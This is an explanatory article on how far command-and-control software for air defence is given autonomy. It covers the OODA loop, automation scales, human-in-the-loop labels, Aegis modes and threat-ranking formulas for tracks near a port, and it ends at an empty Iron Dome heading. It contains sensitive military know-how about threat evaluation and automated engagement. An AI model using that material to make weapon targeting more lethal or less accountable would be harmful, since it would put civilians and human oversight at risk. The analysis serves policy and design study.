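# Autonomous systems as aids to command and control: prioritising threats and tasks, and human intervention

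## Command and control and the observe-orient-decide-act cycle

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Officers at a headquarters collect reports, form a view of the situation, decide what to do, send orders and check whether the orders had the intended effect. Staffs once did all this with maps, riders and field telephones, but software now does part of it. Some systems sort sensor reports and rank threats, while others draft plans or send orders once an officer approves them. Judging how much of this work machines should take over requires a description of the work. Military schools commonly describe it as a cycle of four stages, observe, orient, decide and act, known as the OODA loop. John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of war after retiring from the Air Force in 1975,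 devised the cycle.

### Setting intent and adjusting to events

Through command, the commander sets the intent and the initial conditions: what the force should achieve, which limits it must respect, and who starts with which units and authority. Control is adjustment once events are under way, when the staff compares what is happening with what the commander intended and corrects the difference. For example, ordering a force to keep a harbour open through the night is command, while moving a patrol boat after midnight because a radar has failed on the seaward side is control.

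*AI in Military C2-Systems*, by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues, reports that scholars often criticise NATO's standard definitions of command and control as circular and too focused on control. It compares them with the definitions of McCann and Pigeau, for whom command is "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish a mission" and control is the set of structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. Under McCann and Pigeau's definition, a machine could never command, however capable it became, because command is reserved for humans. That may be a sound principle, but it gives little help in finding out which parts of the work machines do well. The simpler division between setting intent and adjusting leaves that question open.

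*Organic Design for Command and Control* (Boyd, 2026), a 1980s briefing that two former colleagues have re-edited, argues that command must openly shape what a force does, while control should be nearly invisible, revealing what the force is doing without interfering. Boyd took an example from the historian Martin van Creveld. In the June 1967 war, the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish spent most of his time at the command posts of subordinate units or in a helicopter between them. He listened in on their radio networks and had staff officers on half-tracks follow two of his divisions and report to him directly. Once, by listening in, he corrected an "entirely false" picture of the battle that was forming at a subordinate headquarters.

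By the end of the same briefing, Boyd had rejected the term "command and control" in its title. He noted that to control means to regulate and restrain, and he saw the command and control around him as rigid and top-down. He proposed the term "appreciation and leadership" instead. Although his loop appears often in writing on military AI, Boyd also had a low opinion of the usual remedy for failures such as the evacuation of Saigon, which was to buy more sensors, computers and displays.

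### Boyd's loop

Boyd equated the loop with the command and control process. Observation takes in outside reports, unfolding circumstances and the effects of one's own earlier actions. Orientation interprets those observations in the light of experience, expectations and context. Decision selects a response, and action carries it out. Boyd drew the complete loop only once, in a short briefing of 1995, and Air University's *Errata* to his collected briefings shows the labels in full. He wrote "hypothesis" under "decision" and "test" under "action", so a commander's decision is a guess about what will work, which action then tests.

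The drawing has more arrows than the four-stage summary implies. Feed-forward arrows run from observation through orientation and decision to action. Feedback arrows run from decision and from action back to observation, since a choice and its results both give the staff something new to notice. Two more arrows are labelled "implicit guidance and control", and Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes them as running from orientation straight to observation and straight to action. The arrow to observation means that people's existing beliefs influence where they look, and the arrow to action means that a trained crew can respond to a situation it recognises without making a separate decision.

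Orientation therefore affects every other stage of the cycle. Boyd defined it as the images or impressions of the world produced by genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances, and he called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort. For example, two watch officers might see the same slow contact on the same screen. One, after years on fisheries patrol, takes it for a trawler and checks the fishing licences, while the other, who has just come from a war, takes it for a minelayer and asks for a helicopter. Within minutes they are working from different observations. Observations also shape orientation, because what each officer learns from this contact will affect how he interprets the next one.

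Boyd concluded from this that people who have repeatedly gone through the same varied situations together form similar pictures of events, so they can cooperate with few explicit messages and spend little time explaining themselves. He expected a headquarters without such bonds to become preoccupied with its own procedures and eventually disintegrate. He cited Gödel's proof, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics in support, but these can hardly support a claim about organisations. His historical examples are better evidence, though he chose them to fit his argument.

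The psychologist Berndt Brehmer, cited in Small Wars Journal, objected that a diagram with so many feedback paths is not really a loop but a stage model with several loops in it. This seems right as a description of Boyd's 1995 sketch, but the simple loop is much older. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was speaking of operating inside an opponent's loop by the mid-1970s at the latest, and he still described the process as a plain sequence in 1989. Most of the American services borrowed only the four steps, as a convenient way to describe command and control; Polk, in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, names the Marine Corps as the exception.

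### What it means to get inside an opponent's loop

In the common reading, the loop is a race in which both sides go through the same steps and the faster side wins. Van Rijn and colleagues repeat this reading when they write that shortening the loop can decide between success and failure. Much of the case for speed in military AI depends on this reading.

Boyd gave some support to the reading of the cycle as a race. His idea grew out of air combat, where he wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while also out-turning it. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd (2018) generalised this into the principle that, to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary "or, better yet, get inside" the adversary's loop. The race reading leaves out this second aim, which Boyd preferred. A side that merely moves faster may still be easy to predict,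 but when it gets inside the opponent's loop, the opponent's beliefs no longer match events, and the opponent reacts to a situation that has already passed or never existed. The opponent then reacts too strongly to feints and too weakly to real attacks, and each mistake further worsens its understanding of the situation.

One side can get inside the other's loop by shortening the time it takes to act, or by lengthening the adversary's time by clouding his observations and giving him misleading things to interpret. Boyd's summary of how to get inside a loop lists quickness as one of four qualities, alongside being more subtle, more indistinct and more irregular, all while appearing to be otherwise. Grant Hammond, who edited the briefings, adds that rapidity for Boyd included knowing when to slow down.

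*Speed versus Quickness*, on the website Slightly East of New, illustrates the difference with an imaginary contest. Side B has the inherently faster loop but has misread the situation, so it acts promptly in the wrong direction and helps A. The article concludes that Boyd would have credited A with the quicker loop, because A controlled the pace and shape of events. But if "quicker" means "in control of events", saying that the quicker side tends to win adds little. It is clearer to say that B was faster and still lost the initiative. The article also allows that B's speed might let it recover if A failed to press its advantage, so speed keeps some value even for a side that has misread the situation.

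The reading of the cycle as a race has survived even among people who knew the theory well. General Charles Krulak, quoted at the start of *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, summed up what Marines had learned from Boyd as "compressing time, using time as an ally". *Boyd's OODA Loop*, a paper for people who lead teams in conflict, still has to argue that the simple circle is a popular misconception that deprives the idea of much of its power.

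Boyd thought that technical and organisational complexity causes commanders and subordinates to be "captured by their own internal dynamics", so that they stop adapting to outside events. This could be a problem for decision aids, because a staff could install software that shortens every stage of the cycle and then spend the time saved on looking after the software.

### The NATO C2 cycle

The observe-orient-decide-act cycle is a theory of how to confuse an enemy, which makes it an uncertain guide to building a system. "Orient" covers merging two radar reports of the same aircraft, identifying its type, guessing what its operator wants and remembering what happened last week. An engineer could write a specification for the merging and perhaps for the identification, but nobody could write one for all of "orient", and two engineers who tried would build different things. Van Rijn and colleagues,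 two of whom work at NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, similarly complain that the loop is broad and open to many interpretations.

They prefer the NATO C2 cycle, published in 2018 by Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops the alliance's future concepts. The cycle has three phases. Collecting involves gathering and processing data from sensors, higher and subordinate units, and open sources. Decision-making involves interpreting the processed data and choosing a course of action. Effecting involves carrying out that choice. Connecting, at the centre of the cycle, links the three phases.

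These phases make it easier to say where a given piece of software belongs. Van Rijn and colleagues sort AI tools by whether they describe and analyse, predict, or prescribe. Descriptive tools mainly help collect and process data, while prescriptive tools support sensemaking and choice. Predictive tools support both sets of activities. The NATO cycle also treats communications separately. It can therefore represent a jammed radio link as a failure of connecting, which someone can design against, whereas Boyd's sketch could show it only as a missing arrow.

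The NATO cycle also reduces orientation, which in Boyd's sketch reaches into every stage, to sensemaking, a step between collecting data and choosing. A designer who worked from this cycle alone could easily forget that the staff's beliefs had already determined which data the sensors would collect. The model keeps the idea of a race between opponents, since van Rijn and colleagues hold that the speed of the whole cycle is essential to gaining an advantage. They also note that its parts differ in importance and duration. A tool that halves the time of a short phase will therefore hardly shorten the whole cycle.

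### What a decision aid does

A decision aid is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information, or proposes options, for someone who must decide. The most specific recent definition of aids that rely on AI comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) calls them AI-enabled decision support systems and defines them by six functions.

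| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps them connected and current | Sensor reports, imagery, supply figures and chat messages in one store |
| Generate | Produces information that suits one user's role | For an air defender, objects that might pose a threat and the units able to intercept them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer's screen that fits the tasks of that watch |
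| Automate | Performs many of the steps that put a decision into effect | Writes a target assignment in the right format and sends it to the unit |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge, with filters for secrecy or weak links | A short summary for a unit with little bandwidth |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | Fire orders that reach the artillery's own software without retyping |

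A system must perform all six functions to meet the definition. A program that only ranked incoming aircraft would not qualify, though it would be a decision aid in the wider sense. Automating also goes further than the word "aid" implies, because it extends the software's role from decision to action. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's example, the US military's Maven Smart System, target data and fire orders are transferred to artillery units only after a human approves. The six functions do not specify how much a system may do before it needs human approval, which is a matter of levels of automation.

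The stages of the cycle depend on one another, and the later ones all depend on observation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined two possible applications, the resupply of ammunition to artillery and the planning of daily air missions. In both, they concluded that getting access to data would be a bigger problem than writing the software. Much of the data such a system would need is kept in slides and home-made spreadsheets at individual units. The tools in their two cases do not exist yet, so the benefits they describe are projections, but their finding about data concerns how units keep records today.

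### Unidentified aircraft near a port

In a hypothetical example of how the work divides, a commander is in charge of a port's air defence. Before dusk, she exercises command by ordering her forces to protect the fuel terminal and the ships at the quay, keep the ferries running, and not fire over the town without her permission that night. After dark, several small aircraft appear low over the water. They do not answer radio calls or broadcast their identity.

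In the observe stage, the staff uses software to combine radar returns, camera images and coastguard reports into tracks. A track is a detected object that the system follows over time, with its estimated position, course and speed. The software can also search flight notices and message channels continuously and much faster than the watch officers can. The officers still have to judge which source to believe when camera and radar data conflict. They also have to look for gaps in coverage, because by now every camera is pointing out to sea and the road behind the terminal is unobserved. Filters need the same care, because one that discards slow, low objects as birds will reduce clutter on the screen but may also discard an aircraft.

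Next the staff tries to work out what the tracks are. The software compares them with past traffic and offers explanations, such as survey drones, a rescue flight with a dead transmitter, or an attack. It can also show which of the protected places lie ahead of each track. The harbour pilot remembers that a survey company flies here at this season, though never after dark. An intelligence officer recalls that the adversary has sent cheap aircraft against other ports to make the defenders reveal their equipment. Her suggestion concerns what the adversary wants the port to believe, and records of ordinary traffic contain very little about that. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, warns against leaving this stage, orientation, to opaque systems that learned from historical data. He argues that they may make sense of events faster but also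 add a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of uneven reliability each reinterpret the same event. Raska gives no measurements to support this argument, but the port example shows how such a system could mislead the staff, since a tool trained only on survey drones and rescue flights will tend to identify any new track as one or the other.

The commander has to decide how to respond. The software lists the options (a further warning, jamming, an interceptor, gunfire or waiting) and estimates which units are in reach and where debris might fall for each one. It cannot determine whether she should accept more danger to the fuel terminal to spare a possible rescue crew, or whether her orders allow that risk. She chooses jamming. In Boyd's terms, her choice is a hypothesis that someone is steering these aircraft by radio and that they will turn away or come down when the link breaks.

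Once she approves, the software writes the order, sends it to the jamming crew, warns the ferries to expect interference and keeps a record. The crew has to check that nobody nearby depends on the frequencies it is about to block, and the commander has to watch the result and be ready to stop the jamming. Most of the aircraft waver and turn back out to sea, but one flies on, straight and level. It may be steering itself or carrying people. Because the jamming did not turn this aircraft back, the staff exercises control by observing again and adjusting its response. The crew stops jamming in that direction, and a patrol boat leaves the quay to look.

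If the intelligence officer was right, though, the port's prompt reaction has revealed the jammer's position to the adversary. Sending the patrol boat first would have kept the jammer hidden, but it would also have let all the aircraft come closer to the fuel terminal.

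## Degrees of delegation at each stage of the cycle

The port's software in the example above could discard slow, low objects as birds without approval, but it could not send an order to the jamming crew until the commander approved it. Autonomy is set separately for each function, so the software as a whole has no single level of autonomy.

Work (2021) recounts in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* how American weapons acquired autonomous functions piecemeal. The Fido torpedo of 1943 homed in on the sound of a German submarine, but an aircrew chose where to drop it. SAGE, which directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s, automated earlier stages of the cycle. It turned radar reports into tracks and highlighted the defences within range, and human operators then ordered the attack.

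### Automation, autonomy and agents

*Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. On that definition, every autonomous system is also an automated one. Pilling (2015), in *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, separates the two by how well designers can predict what they will do. An automation's designers know the range of its inputs and can work out how it will respond to each. If an input falls outside that range, the system commonly shuts down or hands control back, as an autopilot does. An autonomous system keeps working towards its goal when it receives inputs its designers did not foresee, and may produce an answer they could not have predicted. Pilling therefore classes the airliner system that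 warns pilots of a collision as an automation, even though it gives directions without human approval.

Delegation concerns only a system's authority, meaning whether it needs human approval to perform a function. Authority is easily confused with predictability. A land mine is a very simple device, yet it explodes without anyone's approval. A program that has learned from years of shipping traffic may surprise its own designers, even if it only changes the colour of a symbol on a screen. The term "decision aid" describes only what the software is for, so a decision aid can be predictable or unpredictable.

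An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and uses the result of each step to choose the next, often by operating other programs. Military writers also use the word more loosely. Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* applies "machine agents" to all intelligent machines in an operation. *Agentic Warfare*, by Scale AI, which sells this kind of product, proposes agents for observing, orienting and the planning that precedes a decision. The proposal leaves open how much authority the agents would have. An agent could draft plans and wait for an officer to choose one, or it could send out the orders itself. Even an agent that waits will have made many small choices that nobody approves individually, such as which database to search and when to stop searching.

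### From one scale to four

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control remote manipulators and sensors at different degrees of automation. In the form that Sheridan gave it in a 1992 book, the scale has ten levels:

1. The human does everything without the computer's help.
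2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and must then inform the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts and determines for itself whether to inform the human.
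10. The computer chooses and acts alone, ignoring the human.

The NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) noticed in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* that this scale combines two questions. Levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the choice, while levels 5 to 9 concern how the choice takes effect. Another gap matters more for command and control. The scale starts when there are already actions to choose from, so it does not cover software that selects which radar returns reach the screen.

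*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different extent. Information acquisition is sensing things and bringing them to a person's attention. Information analysis is processing and prediction. Decision and action selection is choosing, and action implementation is carrying out the choice. These functions correspond closely to Boyd's observe, orient, decide and act. Rousseau and Breton, whose work Blaha reviews, arrived at nearly the same list by rewriting Boyd's stages as data-gathering, situation-understanding, action-selection and action-implementation so that engineers could program them.

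The match is weakest at orientation, because information analysis covers only the part of that stage that engineers can specify. Someone who equates the two will tend to think a machine that analyses information has taken over the whole stage.

Proud and colleagues were designing flight-management software for a crewed spacecraft, and their co-workers kept asking how autonomous it should be. Proud's team took the division further by giving each stage of Boyd's loop its own eight-level scale, from complete human responsibility at level 1 to complete computer responsibility at level 8. Three of the levels show how the scales differ.

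| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Computer gathers and shows everything, unfiltered and unranked | Computer is the main source of analysis and prediction; human interprets | Both rank the options; the human's ranking prevails | Computer acts after human approval |
| 5 | Computer shows only filtered information, unranked | Computer interprets; human stands by to take over | Computer ranks the options and shows all results with reasons | Computer acts unless the human vetoes within a time that depends on the situation |
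| 7 | Computer filters and ranks but shows only that it is running | Computer shows its result only if the result fits a programmed context | Computer makes the final ranking and shows a reduced set without reasons | Computer acts and informs the human only if the context requires it; human can override afterwards |

The numbers cannot be compared across columns. Proud and colleagues warn that a 5 for acting has different costs and training needs from a 5 for orienting, so an average over the four columns would be meaningless. A useful description of a system gives four numbers for each function, which may differ between phases of a mission.

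To choose a level, the team had designers, programmers and operators fill in a questionnaire for each function. From the answers they derived the highest level at which people would trust the function and the level with the best ratio of benefit to cost, and they designed to the lower of the two. If people would trust a function up to level 4 and the economics favoured level 6, the engineers would build it at 4, or try to raise trust through further testing and training. The functions for deciding were the least autonomous in every phase of flight. Proud and colleagues connect this to NASA's long practice of having humans make most decisions, so the result may reflect habit as much as a requirement. They had not yet calibrated the scores, and treated them as a relative guide.

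All these scales describe a design better than they predict what its users will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex plants, agree with a critic that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Experiments are needed to establish how people perform at the different levels.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons mostly use three labels instead of numbered levels. A human is in the loop if the system needs approval for each action, on the loop if the system acts without approval but the human can stop it, and out of the loop if neither holds. Sheridan's level 5 puts the human in the loop, and level 6 puts the human on the loop. At level 7, the label depends on whether the system's report arrives in time for the human to stop anything. *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, a Popular Science article explaining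 how the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz define these labels, describes a human on the loop as able to stop future firing. That is a weaker power than stopping an action under way, because a missile already in the air may be impossible to recall.

Labels such as "in the loop" do not specify which function the human controls. The CBU-105, an American bomb described by Work, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. A person chooses the group, and each munition then picks its own vehicle. The US Department of Defense counts such weapons as semi-autonomous because a human selected the group. A human is therefore in the loop for choosing the group but not for choosing individual vehicles. Pilling similarly separates target selection autonomy, the freedom to choose what to attack, from firing autonomy, the freedom to start an attack without asking permission.

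The labels also do not measure danger. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was designed to lie in deep water and release a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine, with no human oversight once a crew had activated it. Work judges its risk of hitting the wrong target extremely low, because it ignored surface ships, civilians do not travel at that depth, and friendly submarines would know where the mines were. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, also left the human out of the loop. Its tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended attacks, especially over larger areas and longer searches. The two weapons carried different risks because they operated in different environments. NIST, the American standards institute, has a framework for unmanned systems that considers how complex the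 mission and surroundings are, as well as how independent the system is from humans.

People do not always mean the same thing by these labels. Pilling's glossary equates "outside the loop" with having no oversight, but then describes supervised autonomy as a human outside the loop who monitors the system in order to override it. American policy avoids the terms. According to Work, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than a human in or on the loop. The 2023 revision kept that phrase, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted. The wording can cover both CAPTOR and a rifle, but it gives a designer little guidance about any particular function.

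### Hidden tracks and single options

A system that only advises might rank tracks by danger and remove the lowest-ranked ones to keep the display readable. It cannot fire or send an order, so it is at level 1 on the Act scale, and every weapon release has a human in the loop. On the Observe scale it is at about level 6, where the computer filters and ranks what people see. Delegation is greater still in practice for any track it removes, because the watch officer has nothing to approve or veto. If that track turns out to be an attacker, the software's filtering, rather than a human decision, is the reason the port did not respond.

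At level 4 of the Observe scale, the computer highlights what it considers relevant but still displays everything. If a system dimmed the low-ranked tracks instead of hiding them, the officer could still notice one that behaved oddly. The drawback is a cluttered display, which on a busy night can hide a track about as effectively as software can. Still, the step from level 4 to level 5 is larger than the numbering implies, because from level 5 upwards the human no longer sees what the machine has set aside.

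A system may act only after approval but present a single option, such as a recommendation to jam, which the commander can accept or refuse. By the usual label she is in the loop, and the system is at level 3 for acting. For deciding, it is close to the top of the scale, because it has done all the ranking and shows her only one result, so she cannot compare options. If she has ten seconds and no alternative on the screen, refusing amounts to choosing inaction. The NASA questionnaire has an item on this difficulty, which concerns how well a person who overrides the computer could produce a solution unaided.

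The wording of an option also influences the choice people make. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) lists such framing effects among the basic problems of decision support. "Jamming protects the terminal in nine cases out of ten" and "jamming loses the terminal in one case out of ten" express the same estimate, but a tired officer may respond to them differently. Approval is more meaningful when the system shows at least one serious alternative and the consequences of waiting.

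### The modes of Aegis

Aegis, the combat system on most large American warships, joins sensors, control software and weapons to detect, track and destroy threats in the air, on the surface and under water. Brookings' *In the Loop* lists four modes, which differ widely in how much they leave to the system. In Semi-Automatic, humans work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot. In Automatic Special, they set priorities, such as destroying bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how. In Automatic, operators receive the data but the system works without them. In Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit.

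The sensors and weapons are the same in all four. In Automatic Special, people still decide what matters most, but they do so before the attack and in general terms. They can also prepare a system in finer detail. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for technical manuals, refers to a "doctrine management function" through which people enter rules that adjust and select a combat system's automated reactions to threats. When a ship fires automatically, it may therefore be carrying out a decision its officers made earlier that day.

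Crews decide how much to delegate to Aegis, according to Rich Calabrese, a director at its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, he says that Aegis could in theory always have run fully autonomously, and that the choice depends on how far its users trust it. He also says that events now move too fast for an operator to be in the loop, but then describes the operator as in the loop because he knows what is happening and can command by negation, letting the system proceed unless he objects. Most writers would call this on the loop. Calabrese has a commercial interest in Aegis, but Work also places it among the systems that can select and engage targets on their own under human supervision, and notes that crews can quickly take back control. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants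 stricter certification, likewise counts Aegis among weapons that can engage without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

How much control people have over what a ship does on its own depends on the rules its crew has entered and who is watching, as well as on the mode. The mode's name does not show what those rules are or whether anyone is watching. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre answers people who claim that Aegis is already an autonomous weapon. He imagines a crew that turns the system to "full auto-special", points the ship at enemy territory and gets off. The software would behave exactly as before, but nobody would be there to switch it off. His name for the mode also fits badly with the Brookings list, where humans set the priorities in Automatic Special.

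### Whether filtering is deciding

Many military writers would let machines observe and orient while people decide. They argue that deciding means choosing a course of action, which software that only gathers and interprets information does not do. On this view, a force can automate all observing and orienting and still leave every decision to humans, as long as officers choose every action.

Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, proposes a division of labour in which machines continuously sense, merge and prioritise while humans apply judgement and authority. But Visser's first reason for keeping a human in the loop is that deciding what matters most, which is what prioritising means, is contextual and subjective. The two positions are compatible only if the human sets the priorities or can effectively review them.

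The premise that interpreting information involves no choice is weak. An article in E-International Relations (2022) argues that decisions are the outputs of a process, so changing the process changes the decision even if the same person makes it. Its best example is the decision point, a moment for which American staffs plan by listing the events to watch for and the course of action that goes with each. If the plan is to commit the reserve once two enemy battalions have crossed a river, software that reports the crossing largely determines the decision, although the commander may still refuse.

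Filtering involves choices of this kind too. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *m* the harm from hiding a hostile track, and *f* the harm from distracting the crew with a harmless one. Showing the track is worthwhile when *p* × *m* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *f*, that is, when *p* exceeds *f* / (*f* + *m*). If missing an attacker is 99 times as harmful as a distraction, the display should show every track with more than a 1 per cent chance of being hostile. If it is 9 times as harmful, the threshold is 10 per cent. On the same evidence, a track with a 5 per cent chance of being hostile would appear under the first threshold but not the second. The difference comes entirely from a judgement about how much harm to risk, and according to the argument, commanders should make such judgements.

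Commanders have never decided alone, because their staffs have always filtered what reaches them. A lookout does not report every gull, and a general never reads most of what his headquarters receives. Defenders of the division can cite this practice, but it counts against their premise, since staffs who filter are making decisions for the commander. Commanders accept this because they can question a staff officer, who has to answer for what he left out.

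A better reply is that a filter can apply a decision a human has already made. An officer who orders the system to hide anything slower than a given speed has made a decision, just as if they had written a standing order. This argument works for automation in Pilling's sense, where people can foresee what the rule will do. It works much less well for a system that has learned its own criteria, because nobody chose the result in a given case and perhaps nobody could have predicted it.

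Some filtering does not affect the commander's decision. Merging two radar reports of one aircraft removes an item from the screen, but no sensible commander would have acted differently on seeing both. A practical test is whether the person in charge might have chosen differently if shown the discarded item. By that test, the argument for automating observation and orientation holds for removing duplicates and most noise, but fails for hiding unidentified aircraft. Keeping those stages manual would not solve the problem, because a crew with more tracks than it can examine also ignores some of them and follows no stated rule in choosing which.

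Checking afterwards helps, but only with information that the system has collected. In one of Visser's scenarios, an uncrewed patrol aircraft changes its own sensor priorities when hostile ships appear, and a mission commander then evaluates the change. She can call up a track that the display has hidden, but if the aircraft has turned its camera away from a stretch of sea, she has no pictures of that area to check.

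## Threat prioritisation

Software needs an estimate of how dangerous each track is before it can filter or rank the tracks on a watch officer's screen. Threat evaluation produces that estimate, and threat prioritisation orders the tracks by it. The danger always depends on the defended asset, which is the place, vessel or force being protected. For example, an aircraft may threaten a port's fuel terminal but not a radar station behind the hills.

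A track threatens an asset if its operator has the capability to damage the asset, the intent to do so, and the opportunity, meaning that the aircraft is or soon will be in position to attack. A loaded bomber on a runway 2,000 km away lacks opportunity, and an allied bomber over the port lacks intent. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) uses only capability and intent, and counts an aircraft's closeness to the asset as part of its capability. Keeping opportunity separate is more useful because opportunity changes from second to second, while an aircraft usually carries the same weapons until it attacks.

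Intent is the hardest of these to estimate, since no sensor measures it. The staff has to infer it from signs such as a course towards the asset, an active fire-control radar or an attempt to avoid tracking. Roux and van Vuuren report three reasons why software infers intent poorly. The pieces of evidence may be far apart in space and time, they come in many different forms, and nobody has a good model of how a particular pilot's intentions produce his behaviour.

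### Identity, threat and value as a target

Threat evaluation comes after detecting an object and identifying what it is and whose it is. In the ground-based air defence units that Roux and van Vuuren describe, a separate system does both, and only tracks that it classes as hostile, near hostile or unknown go on to threat evaluation. Identification errors therefore affect which tracks are evaluated. An attacker that the system labels as friendly gets no threat value, however fast it approaches.

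A track's value as a target is what the defenders would gain by destroying it, which may have little to do with the danger it poses. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) leaves tankers, transports and reconnaissance aircraft out of its threat model because they pose no direct danger to the assets. Yet shooting down a tanker could keep a squadron from reaching the port. A cheap drone on course for the fuel terminal is a serious threat, but its loss would hardly trouble the enemy. Software that mixed the two quantities might rank the tanker above the drone. Assigning interceptors to the ranked threats is part of task prioritisation.

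People ranked air threats long before computers did. Roux and van Vuuren count the Royal Air Force's wartime map rooms among the first decision aids for threat evaluation. In these rooms, servicewomen moved markers across a large map as radar reports came in. Software now ranks threats using rules, geometry, probabilities or scores learned from examples.

### Rule-based flags

The simplest software flags a track when it meets some condition. The condition may be fixed, such as entering a prohibited zone, leaving a safe corridor or jamming the defenders' radar. It may also be a departure from the aircraft's own past behaviour. For example, if an aircraft has averaged 120 m/s with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, and the operator has set the permitted band at three standard deviations either side of the average, the software flags any speed below 105 or above 135 m/s.

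Flags require sensors and a set of airspace rules but almost no knowledge of the enemy, so a unit can use them from its first day. However, a flag is either on or off, so if ten aircraft have flags, the officer still has to rank them. An attacker who stays in the corridor at an airliner's speed raises no flags, while a lost or late civilian aircraft may raise several. If the software recalculates the average over a moving window, the comparison with past behaviour can also miss an aircraft that accelerates slowly enough, because the accepted band shifts with the aircraft's speed.

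Designers can combine conditions into graded rules, such as "if the aircraft is near and fast and low, the threat is high". Fuzzy logic lets a condition such as "near" hold to a degree, which makes the change from one grade to the next more gradual. Taşdemir and Atan (2026) point out in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* that the number of rules grows with the number of criteria. With three grades for each criterion, covering every combination takes 81 rules for four criteria and 59,049 for ten. Experts have to write or check those rules, so such systems tend to use few criteria.

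### Range, closest approach and time to arrival

A kinematic measure uses only the track's position and motion relative to the asset. Range is the distance between them. The closest point of approach is the point on the aircraft's present course that lies nearest to the asset. If *r* is the aircraft's position measured from the asset and *v* is its velocity, both as vectors, the time to that point is

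*t* = −(*r* · *v*) / |*v*|²

and the passing distance is |*r* + *v* *t*|. A negative *t* means that the aircraft is already moving away. For an aircraft heading straight for the asset, the passing distance is zero and *t* is simply range divided by speed.

Three invented tracks near a port show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Track | Range | Speed | Passing distance | Time to closest approach | Time to arrival |
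|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 km | 300 m/s | 0 km | 200 s | 200 s |
| B | 30 km | 60 m/s | 0 km | 500 s | 500 s |
| C | 40 km | 250 m/s | 25 km | 125 s | Does not arrive |

Ranking the tracks by range puts B first, although B needs more than eight minutes to reach the port. Ranking by time to closest approach puts C first, because C reaches its nearest point in about 125 seconds, after flying √(40² − 25²) ≈ 31.2 km at 250 m/s, but that point is 25 km from the port. Ranking by time to arrival, counting only tracks heading for the port, puts A first at 200 seconds and B second, and excludes C.

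Time to arrival is the best of these measures for the port's commander if every aircraft holds its course and must reach the port to do harm. Neither assumption is safe for C. If C turned towards the port now, it would arrive in just over 160 seconds, before A. Roux and van Vuuren describe a measure for this worst case, which assumes that an aircraft turns as tightly as it can and then flies straight at the asset at top speed. C might also carry a missile with a range of 30 km. It would then come within range of the port in about 59 seconds without turning, while A would need 100 seconds with the same missile. The right order therefore depends on C's weapons and its pilot's intent, which cannot be determined from the geometry.

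These measures also depend on the radar. According to Roux and van Vuuren, a typical medium-range surveillance radar measures each aircraft's position every two to four seconds, and the direction may be off by half a degree. For A, at 60 km, that is a sideways error of about 500 metres. A flies only 1,200 metres in four seconds, so if two successive readings erred in opposite directions, the course drawn through them would be wrong by about 40 degrees. Tracking software avoids this by averaging many readings, but it then takes longer to detect a real turn.

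In Roux and van Vuuren's method for defending several assets, commanders give each asset *k* a priority *V* before the unit deploys, with all the priorities adding up to 1. An aircraft's overall threat value is the sum of its threats to each asset, each multiplied by that asset's priority. Suppose one aircraft scores 0.3 against the fuel terminal and 0.9 against the quay, and another scores 0.7 and 0.2. With equal priorities, the totals are 0.60 and 0.45. If the commander gives the terminal a priority of 0.7 and the quay 0.3, the totals become 0.48 and 0.55, so the second aircraft now ranks higher although neither has moved.

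### Iron Dome's predicted impact points

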